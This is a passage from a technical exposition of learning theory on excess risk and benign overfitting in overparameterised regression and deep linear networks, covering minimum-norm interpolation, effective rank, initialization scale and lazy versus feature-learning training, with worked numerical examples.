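# Excess risk and overparameterisation in deep networks: the effect of depth, width and initialization

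## What is excess risk, and what do depth, width and initialization mean here?

Excess risk is a trained model's error on new data minus the error of the best possible predictor. Even the best predictor has some error, because labels contain randomness that can't be predicted from the input. Subtracting this unavoidable error leaves only the error due to the learning procedure.

Excess risk is of special interest for deep neural networks, which are often overparameterised, meaning that they have far more adjustable weights than the training data can determine. Such networks can fit every training label exactly, including random errors, and infinitely many settings of the weights do this. Their excess risk therefore depends on which of those settings training reaches. That depends in turn on the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width), and the size of the random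 starting weights (initialization).

### The regression setting

Regression means predicting a number. The training data are $n$ independent pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers and each label $y_i$ is a single number:

$$y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $f^*(x)$ is the average label at input $x$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the label noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected squared error on a fresh pair. The best predictor is $f^*$ itself, and its risk is $\sigma^2$. Subtracting gives

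$$\text{excess risk of } f \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]-\sigma^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big].$$

The second equality holds because the noise in a fresh label has nothing to do with $f$, so the cross term averages to zero.

In linear regression, excess risk is measured against the best linear predictor, $x^\top\theta^*$, as in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019). If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a coefficient vector $\theta$ has excess risk $(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)$. An error of a given size therefore adds more excess risk in directions where the inputs vary more. For example, take two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01. An error of 1 in the first coefficient adds 1 to the excess risk, while the same error in the second adds only 0.01. A model could therefore have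 a fairly large error in the second coefficient with little effect on its excess risk.

The expected excess risk is the sum of two parts, the squared bias and the variance. Both are defined by imagining that we keep the training inputs fixed, redraw the label noise many times, and retrain each time. The squared bias is the error of the average of the resulting predictors, and the variance is how much the individual predictors scatter around that average.

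When the linear model is correct and $d<n$, ordinary least squares is unbiased. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain why bias appears once $d>n$. The $n$ training inputs span an $n$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, called the row space of the data matrix $X$ (whose rows are the inputs). The data provide no information about the null-space component of $\theta^*$, which is the part orthogonal to the row space. With 100 examples and 400 independent features of equal variance, the row space captures on average a quarter of the squared length of $\theta^*$. Neural networks also have a source of variation that plain regression lacks, since their random starting weights differ from run to run even on the same data.

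### Interpolation, and why it looked hopeless

A predictor interpolates when $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every training example. In the classical picture, bias falls and variance rises as a model gains capacity, so test error follows a U-shaped curve whose minimum comes well before a perfect fit to the training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, cite a standard textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

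Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces that verdict to the way statisticians used to score predictions, which was at the training inputs themselves with freshly drawn labels. Under that scoring, interpolation always adds error. An interpolating model predicts $f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$ at $x_i$ and the new label is $f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i'$, so the error is $\varepsilon_i'-\varepsilon_i$, with expected square $2\sigma^2$. Half of this is unavoidable, and the other half is excess risk, which is the same for every interpolating model regardless of how many parameters it has.

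Curth's argument does not apply at inputs the model has not seen. The predictor must fit the noisy label at $x_i$, but that noise need not affect its predictions elsewhere. Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, describes a harmless interpolator as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that fits the noise. When training inputs recur at test time, as they may when coarse measurements give different people identical records, Curth's argument does apply, and fitting the noise makes predictions worse.

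Interpolation, where a model fits its training data perfectly, began to draw serious attention in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues got state-of-the-art networks to fit completely random labels. Belkin and colleagues then found that test error peaks at the capacity where a perfect fit first becomes possible, and often falls again as capacity grows (double descent). According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can describe this curve rigorously for linear regression and a few related models, but they don't yet have a complete account.

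### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The claim that interpolation can be harmless is too vague to prove or refute. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) makes it precise by considering how the excess risk behaves as $n$ grows when the labels are noisy. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it converges to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without bound.

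Tempered, catastrophic and benign overfitting each have a simple example. One-nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training input, is tempered. With more data, the closest input gets closer to $x$, so the prediction tends to $f^*(x)$ plus the noise in that input's label, and for a continuous $f^*$ the excess risk tends to $\sigma^2$. A polynomial of just high enough degree to pass through all $n$ points is catastrophic because it swings wildly between them. A benign example is a weighted average of the training labels in which each point's weight goes to infinity as $x$ approaches it, which gives a smooth curve with a narrow spike at each training point.

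Curth reasonably objects to the term "benign overfitting" because "overfitting" already implies that the fit did harm, which makes the phrase close to a contradiction. She prefers "benign interpolation", but the older term remains in common use.

A more important complication is what else grows with $n$. Mallinar and colleagues keep the input dimension $d$ fixed, since a real task has a fixed number of inputs. Many results showing benign overfitting need $d$ to grow faster than $n$, and Hastie and colleagues let both grow at a fixed ratio (the proportional limit). Results for similar methods can differ between these limits without contradicting each other. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression is benign, using a count of comparable low-variance input directions that they call the effective rank.

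### Depth, width and starting scale

A fully connected network with $L$ weight layers and width $m$ computes

$$f(x) = W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big).$$

$W_1$ is an $m\times d$ matrix, the middle matrices are $m\times m$, and $W_L$ is a single row of $m$ numbers. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For $L\ge 2$ the network has $md+(L-2)m^2+m$ weights. For example, it has 1,101,000 weights when $d=100$, $m=1000$ and $L=3$. Plain linear regression is the case $L=1$.

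Removing $\phi$ leaves a deep linear network, $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x$. With any number of layers, it computes $x^\top\theta$ for some vector $\theta$, so it can represent exactly the same functions as linear regression. If extra linear layers change the excess risk, the change must therefore come from how training changes the weights, not from greater expressive power. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note that these models keep several difficult features of deep learning, including a non-convex loss and nonlinear training dynamics, but can still be analysed exactly.

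"Initialization scale" has two meanings, and mixing them up causes trouble. One is per layer: the entries of $W_1$ start as independent random numbers with standard deviation $\alpha$, and those of $W_L$ with standard deviation $\beta$. The other is the typical size of the function the network computes before training. For a two-layer linear network the output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms, so its standard deviation is

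$$\alpha\beta\sqrt{m}\,\|x\|.$$

With $m=10{,}000$ and an input of length 1, the starting output is about 0.01 both for $\alpha=\beta=0.01$ and for $\alpha=1$ with $\beta=0.0001$, but the layers of the two networks are balanced very differently.

In a linear or ReLU network with $L$ layers and no constant offsets, multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Doubling all the weights of a five-layer network therefore makes its output 32 times larger. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to show that, for such networks, training from initial weights scaled by $c$ is equivalent to training from the original weights with the output multiplied by $c^L$.

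### Gradient flow and implicit bias

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ fastest. Gradient flow is the limit as the step size goes to zero, when the weights follow a smooth path $\dot w=-\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)$. Theorists like it because it removes the step size from the problem.

When many weight settings interpolate, gradient flow still ends at a particular one. Implicit bias is the name for this systematic selection, which nobody wrote into the loss. Linear regression shows how it works. The gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the training inputs, so if $\theta$ starts at zero it can never leave the row space of $X$. Only one interpolating vector lies in that space, provided the training inputs are linearly independent:

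$$\hat\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

The estimator $\hat\theta$ satisfies $X\hat\theta = y$, so it fits the training data exactly. Every other interpolator equals $\hat\theta$ plus a nonzero vector orthogonal to the row space of $X$, and so has a larger norm. This is why $\hat\theta$ is called the minimum-norm interpolator.

With a single training input $(2,1)$ and label 5, the formula gives $\hat\theta=(2,1)$. The vectors $(2.5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ fit just as well but are longer. If gradient flow starts at $(1,-2)$ instead of zero, it ends at $(3,-1)$, because the starting vector is orthogonal to the training input and the gradient never changes that component. So even in a one-layer model, a different initialization can lead to a different predictor that still fits perfectly but, in general, has a different excess risk.

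The solution with the smallest norm is only a sensible one if the parameters are scaled sensibly. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted several one-dimensional functions with the first $p$ members of a standard family of polynomials. With fewer polynomials than data points, the test error depended sharply on $p$, and rescaling the polynomials made no difference. With more polynomials than data points, any large $p$ did well, but the scaling began to matter because it determines how much each polynomial adds to the norm. Past the point of interpolation, the way a model is parameterised therefore affects which function it learns.

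### Lazy and feature-learning training

For a neural network the corresponding question is whether training changes the features or only how the network combines them. Near its starting weights $w_0$, any smooth network is approximately

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)^\top(w-w_0),$$

which is linear in the weights though not in $x$. If this approximation stays accurate until the end, training is just linear regression on the fixed features $\nabla f(x;w_0)$. All that matters about those features is their inner products, $K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w_0)^\top\nabla f(x';w_0)$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the weights move far enough that the kernel itself changes with the data.

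Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found that the scale of a network's output controls how much its features change during training. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number $s$, the weights need to move only about $1/s$ as far to produce the same change in the prediction, so the features barely change.

A network with one hidden neuron and no activation function, $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$, makes this visible. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved its training dynamics exactly. Its tangent kernel is

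$$K(x,x')=a^2\,x^\top x'+(w^\top x)(w^\top x').$$

Under gradient flow, $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ change at the same rate, so $a^2-\|w\|^2$ stays at its initial value. Suppose training starts at $a=c$ and $w=0$, and the learned vector $aw$ ends with length 1.

If $c=10$, conservation means that $a$ must end at 10.0005 and $w$ at length 0.1. The kernel changes by about one part in ten thousand, which is lazy training. If $c=0.1$, $a$ grows tenfold to 1.0025 and $w$ ends at length 0.9975. The kernel is then about a hundred times larger for most directions and two hundred times larger along the learned one, so the network is twice as responsive to the learned direction as to the others.

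Both runs still end at the same predictor. Since $w$ starts at zero and moves only along training inputs, $aw$ stays in the row space, and training ends at the minimum-norm interpolator for any $c$. A change of regime therefore need not change the excess risk. Initialization does affect the final predictor if $w$ starts with a component orthogonal to the training inputs, because training leaves that component unchanged and the final predictor contains it multiplied by the final $a$. Other architectures are more sensitive to initialization. In a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, Woodworth and colleagues proved that a large initialization leads to the minimum-norm interpolator and a very small one to a sparse solution, with most coefficients near zero.

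Nonlinear networks show the same switch. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the target's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the training error still fell.

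### Why the choices are hard to separate

The rest of the subject concerns which choices of $L$, $m$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change the excess risk of an interpolating network for the same training data, and whether the answer is the same with and without nonlinearities.

Width and initialization interact, however. If $m$ grows while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, the starting function grows like $\sqrt m$, so an experiment that varies width also varies scale. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) makes clear that infinite width does not necessarily make training lazy, though early work on very wide networks attributed lazy training to width. Simon and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on how the last layer is scaled. Scaling it down by $1/\sqrt m$ gives lazy training in the limit, while scaling it down by $1/m$ lets the features move. A claim about the effect of width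 therefore means little without a rule for how the starting weights shrink as $m$ grows. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes, set by the overall and relative scales of the layers, and finds that for some tasks an intermediate point generalises best.

Results for linear networks may not always carry over to ReLU networks. Kunin and colleagues found that linear networks learn features quickly only when their layers start out balanced, but in ReLU networks, an unbalanced start that makes the early layers learn faster can speed up feature learning.

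## When can plain linear regression fit noise without harm?

Plain linear regression is a network with one weight layer, so it has no depth or width to vary. Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, and the excess risk depends only on the data: the number of examples, how much the inputs vary in each direction, and which directions carry the signal. This is the baseline for measuring the effect of extra layers.

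### Inputs of equal variance

The simplest case has $d$ uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1. Let $r^2=\|\theta^*\|^2$ be the squared length of the true coefficient vector. In 2019 Hastie and colleagues proved that as $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution tends to

$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{d/n}{1-d/n} & \text{if } d<n,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{d}\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{d/n-1} & \text{if } d>n.\end{cases}$$

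When $d<n$, the estimator is ordinary least squares, and its excess risk is entirely variance. When $d>n$, the term $r^2(1-n/d)$ is the squared bias, which comes from the part of $\theta^*$ outside the row space.

The other term, $\sigma^2/(d/n-1)$, is the variance. It falls as $d$ grows because the interpolator can spread the fit to the noise over more coefficients, which makes the sum of their squares smaller. For example, one coefficient of 1 has a square of 1, but ten coefficients of 0.1 have squares that add up to only 0.1. At $d=n$, only one coefficient vector fits the data, and it has to fit the noise even if that requires very large coefficients.

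With $r^2=\sigma^2=1$ the formula gives these values:

| $d/n$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Excess risk | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 10.09 | 1.5 | 1.01 |

This is double descent in the input dimension. (Double descent in a network's width is a separate matter, because extra width adds no inputs.)

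In this setting, the interpolator never beats a model that always predicts zero, which has excess risk $r^2=1$. The interpolator's excess risk is above 1 at every $d>n$ and falls towards 1 in the second descent, as its coefficients shrink towards zero. Least squares with $d<n/2$ has excess risk below 1.

A stronger signal helps only a little. With $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, interpolation beats predicting zero once $d/n$ exceeds 1.25. Its lowest excess risk is about 3.5, at $d/n\approx1.8$, compared with 5 for predicting zero. Least squares at $d/n=0.5$ still has an excess risk of 1. Hastie and colleagues found that the lowest risk in this setting always lies below $d=n$, and that well-tuned ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared norm of the coefficients, beats the interpolator at every ratio.

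Each value of $d$ in these curves is a different problem, with its own true coefficient vector of the same norm. Hastie and colleagues also studied labels that depend on some inputs the model doesn't see. In that setting, adding inputs lets the model capture more of the true function, so the bias can fall too, and the lowest risk can lie beyond $d=n$.

In another variant, the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, and the labels depend on those hidden variables. For natural parameter choices, the risk then keeps falling as $d/n$ grows, and interpolation becomes the best form of ridge regression. This happens because the hidden variables create a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and these directions contain the signal.

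With equal variances, by contrast, overfitting is tempered if $d/n$ stays fixed above 1. If $d/n$ goes to infinity, the variance vanishes, so the noise does no harm. But the bias tends to $r^2$, meaning the model learns nothing about the signal.

### Effective rank

Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2019 which covariances make the variance vanish. Rotate the coordinates so that the inputs are uncorrelated, and sort their variances as $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$. These are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. For any cut-off $k$, define

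$$s_k=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i,\qquad r_k=\frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{s_k^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

The tail is what remains after removing the $k$ directions with the largest variance. Its total variance is $s_k$, and $r_k$ and $R_k$ are two ways of counting how many directions of comparable variance it contains. (The effective rank $r_k$ is unrelated to the length $r$ above.) If the tail consists of 1,000 equal eigenvalues, both counts are 1,000. If its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on forever, then $r_k=2$ and $R_k=3$, even though the tail has infinitely many directions. In general $r_k\le R_k\le r_k^2$.

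Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b>1$ is a constant that depends only on how heavy-tailed the inputs are. In words, $k^*$ is the number of large directions one has to set aside before the remainder has many more comparable directions than there are examples. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain constant fraction of $n$, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$. Otherwise the variance is, up to constant factors,

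$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

They proved this as both an upper and a lower bound. The noise is therefore harmless in the limit if and only if $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ both go to zero. Overparameterisation is essential for this, but having more parameters than examples is not enough. The extra directions must be numerous and have similar variance.

### Where the noise goes

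Splitting each input into its $k$ large directions and its tail shows where these terms come from. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) organises its analysis this way. For fixed coefficients $\theta_{\text{top}}$ on the large directions, the question is how small a norm the tail coefficients can have while still fitting what remains, $u=y-X_{\text{top}}\theta_{\text{top}}$.

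For the Euclidean norm, the shortest tail vector that reproduces $u$ has squared length

$$u^\top\big(X_{\text{tail}}X_{\text{tail}}^\top\big)^{-1}u.$$

The $n\times n$ matrix in brackets contains the inner products between the tails of the training inputs. If $r_k\ge bn$, all its eigenvalues are within a constant factor of $s_k$, with high probability. This is the core of the proof by Bartlett and colleagues. Intuitively, every tail has squared length of about $s_k$, and the tails of two different inputs are nearly orthogonal because there are so many directions. So the matrix is roughly $s_k$ times the identity, and fitting $u$ requires weights with squared norm of about $\|u\|^2/s_k$.

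The minimum-norm interpolator therefore chooses its top coefficients to make

$$\|\theta_{\text{top}}\|^2+\frac{1}{s_k}\|y-X_{\text{top}}\theta_{\text{top}}\|^2$$

as small as possible. That is ridge regression on the large directions, with a penalty of $s_k/n$ per example. Nobody added a penalty; the tail supplies it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, write the current bounds for ridge regression in this form. The effective penalty is the explicit one plus $s_{k^*}/n$, and interpolation is the case where the explicit penalty is zero.

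The two variance terms now follow. Estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ examples costs about $\sigma^2/n$ each, which gives $\sigma^2k/n$. In the tail, the coefficient on direction $i$ is roughly $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,(z_i^\top\varepsilon)/s_k$, where $z_i$ lists the $n$ training values of that input, rescaled to variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ lists the label noise. Its average square is $\lambda_i n\sigma^2/s_k^2$. An error in direction $i$ counts towards the excess risk with weight $\lambda_i$, so the tail adds

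$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\cdot\frac{\lambda_i n\sigma^2}{s_k^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{R_k}.$$

The interpolator uses the many low-variance tail directions to fit label noise with little effect on predictions at new inputs. The tail coefficients include a multiple of each training input's own tail components, so at that input thousands of tiny contributions have the same sign and add up to the noise in its label. At a new input, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. With 100 examples and 10,000 tail directions of equal variance, the remaining sum has a standard deviation of about $0.1\sigma$.

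The built-in penalty also distorts the signal. The original 2019 bound on the bias was loose, and Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced it with a sharper one. Up to constants, the squared bias is

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i(\theta_i^*)^2+\left(\frac{s_k}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(\theta_i^*)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The interpolator loses all the signal in the tail. It recovers signal in the large directions with some shrinkage, which is mild where $\lambda_i$ is well above $s_k/n$. Tsigler and Bartlett proved a matching lower bound that averages over random signs of the true coefficients.

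A covariance with the right effective ranks isn't enough by itself, because predictions can still be bad if the signal lies in the same tail that absorbs the noise. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) gives the current necessary and sufficient conditions. The two variance terms must vanish, and so must the signal in the tail and $s_{k^*}/n$ times the squared length of the top coefficients.

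### A worked example

A spiked covariance has a few large eigenvalues and many small equal ones. For example, with $n=100$ examples, ten eigenvalues of 1, and $d-10$ eigenvalues of 0.01, the natural cut-off is $k=10$, which gives $r_k=R_k=d-10$ and $s_k=0.01(d-10)$. At $d=1{,}000$ the variance term is $10/100+100/990\approx0.20$, and the built-in penalty is $s_k/n=9.9/100\approx0.10$.

These bounds hide unknown constants, but a more precise formula can check them. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use a standard approximation that is accurate for Gaussian and similar inputs. First find the number $\kappa$ that solves

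$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n.$$

Then, with $v=\frac1n\sum_i\big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\big)^2$, the excess risk is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-v}\left(\kappa^2\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i(\theta_i^*)^2}{(\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}+\sigma^2v\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ acts as the built-in penalty. In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.099, 0.207 and 1.04 at the three dimensions below, close to $s_k/n$ each time. The last three columns of the table use this formula, with $\sigma^2=1$ and a signal of squared length 1 that lies in the ten large directions.

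| $d$ | $s_k/n$ | $k/n+n/R_k$ | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Extra low-variance inputs reduce the variance part of the excess risk, as the effective ranks predict. They also raise the built-in penalty. At $d=10{,}000$ the penalty is as large as the variance of the directions that carry the signal, so the interpolator shrinks those coefficients by about half. The excess risk therefore first falls and then rises as $d$ grows. At $d=100{,}000$ it would be about 0.83, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

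The simple expression $k/n+n/R_k$ overstates the variance threefold at $d=10{,}000$, because the term $k/n$ does not include the effect of heavy shrinkage, which makes the ten large coefficients less sensitive to noise. The expression holds only up to constants, so a threefold gap is consistent with it.

Still, at $n=100$ and $d=1{,}000$, with the same noise and a signal of the same length, interpolation has an excess risk of 0.21 here, compared with 1.01 when the variances are equal.

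For the excess risk to go to zero, the number of low-variance directions must outgrow $n$ while their total variance stays small compared with $n$. Chatterji and Long (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, state that for the spiked model with small eigenvalue $\epsilon$ and a signal of bounded length, it is enough that $k/n$, $n/d$ and $\epsilon d/n$ all go to zero. One of their examples has $k=5$, $d=n^2$ and $\epsilon=1/n^2$. At $n=100$ there are 10,000 inputs, nearly all with variance 0.0001. The variance term is about 0.06 and the built-in penalty about 0.01, and both are about ten times smaller at $n=1{,}000$.

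The implicit penalty from the tail can also be too large. Tsigler and Bartlett showed that with few high-variance directions, a flat tail and a strong signal, a negative ridge penalty can lower the risk by cancelling part of the shrinkage from the tail.

### Why a fixed covariance is rarely benign

In the spiked example the covariance changes as $n$ grows. A more natural experiment fixes the problem and collects more data. Since a fixed finite number of inputs would eventually be smaller than $n$, the inputs must have infinitely many dimensions if the model is to keep interpolating. Bartlett and colleagues proved that benign overfitting is then a knife-edge case. If

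$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{k^{\alpha}\,\ln^{\beta}(k+1)},$$

the covariance meets their conditions for benign overfitting only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$.

The effective ranks explain why. Suppose $\lambda_k=k^{-2}$. The sum of the eigenvalues beyond $k$ is about $1/k$ and the next eigenvalue is about $1/k^2$, so $r_k\approx k$. The smallest $k$ with $r_k\ge bn$ is therefore $k^*\approx bn$, and $k^*/n$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. The same is true of $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}$ for every $\alpha>1$, because $r_k\approx k/(\alpha-1)$. Power-law eigenvalues also matter for neural kernels.

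If the eigenvalues decay more slowly, with $\alpha<1$, or with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta\le1$, their sum is infinite, so the inputs would have infinite average squared length. Only a narrow range of decay rates is slow enough to leave a large effective rank and fast enough to keep the sum finite.

Even in the narrow case $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, $r_k$ grows like $k\ln k$, so both variance terms shrink only like $1/\ln n$. Increasing the sample from ten thousand examples to a hundred million halves them.

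Fitting noise without harm is much easier if the covariance can change with $n$. Suppose $\lambda_k=k^{-(1+a_n)}$, where the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the excess risk is then of order $1/(a_nn)+a_n$, capped at a constant. Choosing $a_n=1/\sqrt n$ makes both terms equal to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 at ten thousand examples.

Overfitting can also be benign when the dimension is finite but grows with the number of examples $n$. The sequence $\lambda_k=k^{-1/2}$ has a finite sum when cut off at $d$ inputs, and overfitting is then benign if $d$ grows faster than $n$ but slower than $n^2$. With a thousand examples, that suggests a dimension well above a thousand and well below a million.

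Bartlett and colleagues regard a different finite case as the generic one. The eigenvalues decay exponentially, but each of the $d$ inputs also carries a little independent noise of variance $\epsilon$, so no eigenvalue falls below $\epsilon$. Overfitting is benign if $d$ grows faster than $n$ and the total variance of this input noise, $\epsilon d$, is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the decaying part of the spectrum still exceeds it in a number of directions proportional to $n$. Those directions count towards $k^*$, so the variance doesn't vanish.

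How reassuring this is depends on which limit better describes practice. A real task has a fixed number of inputs, which favours the pessimistic result for a fixed covariance. But training sets are finite, and at a given $n$ the two variance terms may be small enough that fitting the noise does little harm.

Benign overfitting is also hard to verify because small changes in the covariance can eliminate it. Imanov and colleagues constructed pairs of covariances whose difference becomes negligible relative to their size as $n$ grows, yet the variance tends to zero for one and to about $0.17\sigma^2$ for the other. This can happen because the tail eigenvalues are so small that a change negligible relative to the largest eigenvalue can be huge relative to them. So estimating the covariance to within a small relative error isn't enough to tell whether interpolation is safe. In contrast, adding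 $k$ directions changes $v$ by at most $3k/n$, however large their variance, so a few extra directions have almost no effect.

### What the results assume

The 2019 theorem assumes squared loss, labels whose average is a linear function of the inputs, and noise that has variance of at least $\sigma^2$ at every input and is sub-Gaussian (its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). Its most demanding assumption is that the inputs, after rotation and rescaling, have independent sub-Gaussian components. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, but many natural features don't. If $z$ is a single random number, then $\cos z$, $\cos 2z$ and $\cos 3z$ can be uncorrelated, but they are far from independent because they are all functions of $z$. Kernel methods use features of this kind, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't cover the neural tangent kernel.

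Later work has loosened the assumption. Tsigler and Bartlett require only that the rescaled input vector is sub-Gaussian as a whole and that the length of its tail is rarely much smaller than average. These conditions cover many polynomial kernels. For convenience, Wu and colleagues assume independent components again in their comparisons, but they call the requirement "somewhat restrictive". Adamczak and colleagues give upper bounds for inputs from much heavier-tailed distributions.

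"Benign" means that fitting the noise does little harm, but another method may still do better. Wu and colleagues compared ridge regression with early-stopped gradient descent on all linear regression problems that meet their assumptions. When the stopping time is set inversely to the ridge penalty, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant factor times that of ridge. On some problems, even with the best penalty, ridge has a higher excess risk by a power of $n$. Interpolation is ridge regression with no penalty, so stopping early can beat it by a wide margin.

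The results also depend on gradient descent favouring the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. Other optimisers favour interpolators that are smallest in other norms. In some regimes, for example, Adam selects the interpolator whose largest coefficient in absolute value is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir proved that benign overfitting can also occur for many other norms, under conditions much like those above, but not for the sum of absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm), which favours sparse solutions. For inputs that are rescaled random signs, the excess risk of the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator can grow like $\sigma^2\log n$, although for Gaussian inputs the same method can overfit benignly.

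Favouring sparse solutions can increase the error even when the true coefficients are sparse. Adamczak and colleagues describe an earlier result for Gaussian inputs with a single nonzero true coefficient and $d=n^2$. The minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator has an error of order $\sigma^2/\log n$, while minimising a norm that favours sparsity slightly less gives an error close to $\sigma^2/n$. Concentrating weight on a few inputs helps an interpolator find the signal, but leaves fewer inputs over which to spread the noise.

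## Does adding linear layers change the excess risk?

Extra linear layers can change the excess risk only through the null-space component of the predictor, which the training data do not determine. With random initial weights, this component increases the excess risk on average. It can reduce the risk if the network starts close to the true function or if its layers have a special structure.

When $n\ge d$ and the inputs span the whole space, the null space contains only the zero vector, so only one coefficient vector minimises the training loss. In this case, which Wendin and Altafini survey, a deep linear network has no bad local minima, so training ends at ordinary least squares whatever the depth, unless it stalls at a saddle point. The rest of this section covers $d>n$, where Chatterji and Long analysed networks of any depth $L\ge2$.

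### What all interpolators have in common

Let $P=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X$, the matrix that projects a vector onto the row space of $X$. Chatterji and Long's Lemma 4.1 concerns any coefficient vector $\theta$ that fits the training labels exactly. Since $X\theta=y$,

$$P\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y=\hat\theta.$$

So the row-space component of every interpolator is the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\theta$. The proof does not depend on how $\theta$ was found, so it applies to networks of any depth and width, and to any training method that fits the training data perfectly. Two interpolators can differ only in the null-space component, $\theta_\perp=\theta-\hat\theta$.

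Suppose the only training input is $x=(2,1)$, with label $y$. The input covariance is the identity and the true coefficients are $(0.5,0)$, so $y=1+\varepsilon$. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(0.4,0.2)y$. The interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is $(0.5,0)y$, which uses only the first coordinate of $x$. Their difference is $(0.1,-0.2)y$, which is orthogonal to $x$, as the lemma requires.

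### Splitting the risk

Write $\theta^*_\perp$ for the null-space component of the true coefficients, and $\eta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon$ for the part of $\hat\theta$ that fits the noise. Substituting $y=X\theta^*+\varepsilon$ gives $\theta-\theta^*=\theta_\perp-\theta^*_\perp+\eta$. With the shorthand $\|v\|_\Sigma^2=v^\top\Sigma v$, the excess risk of any interpolator is therefore exactly

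$$\|\theta_\perp-\theta^*_\perp+\eta\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

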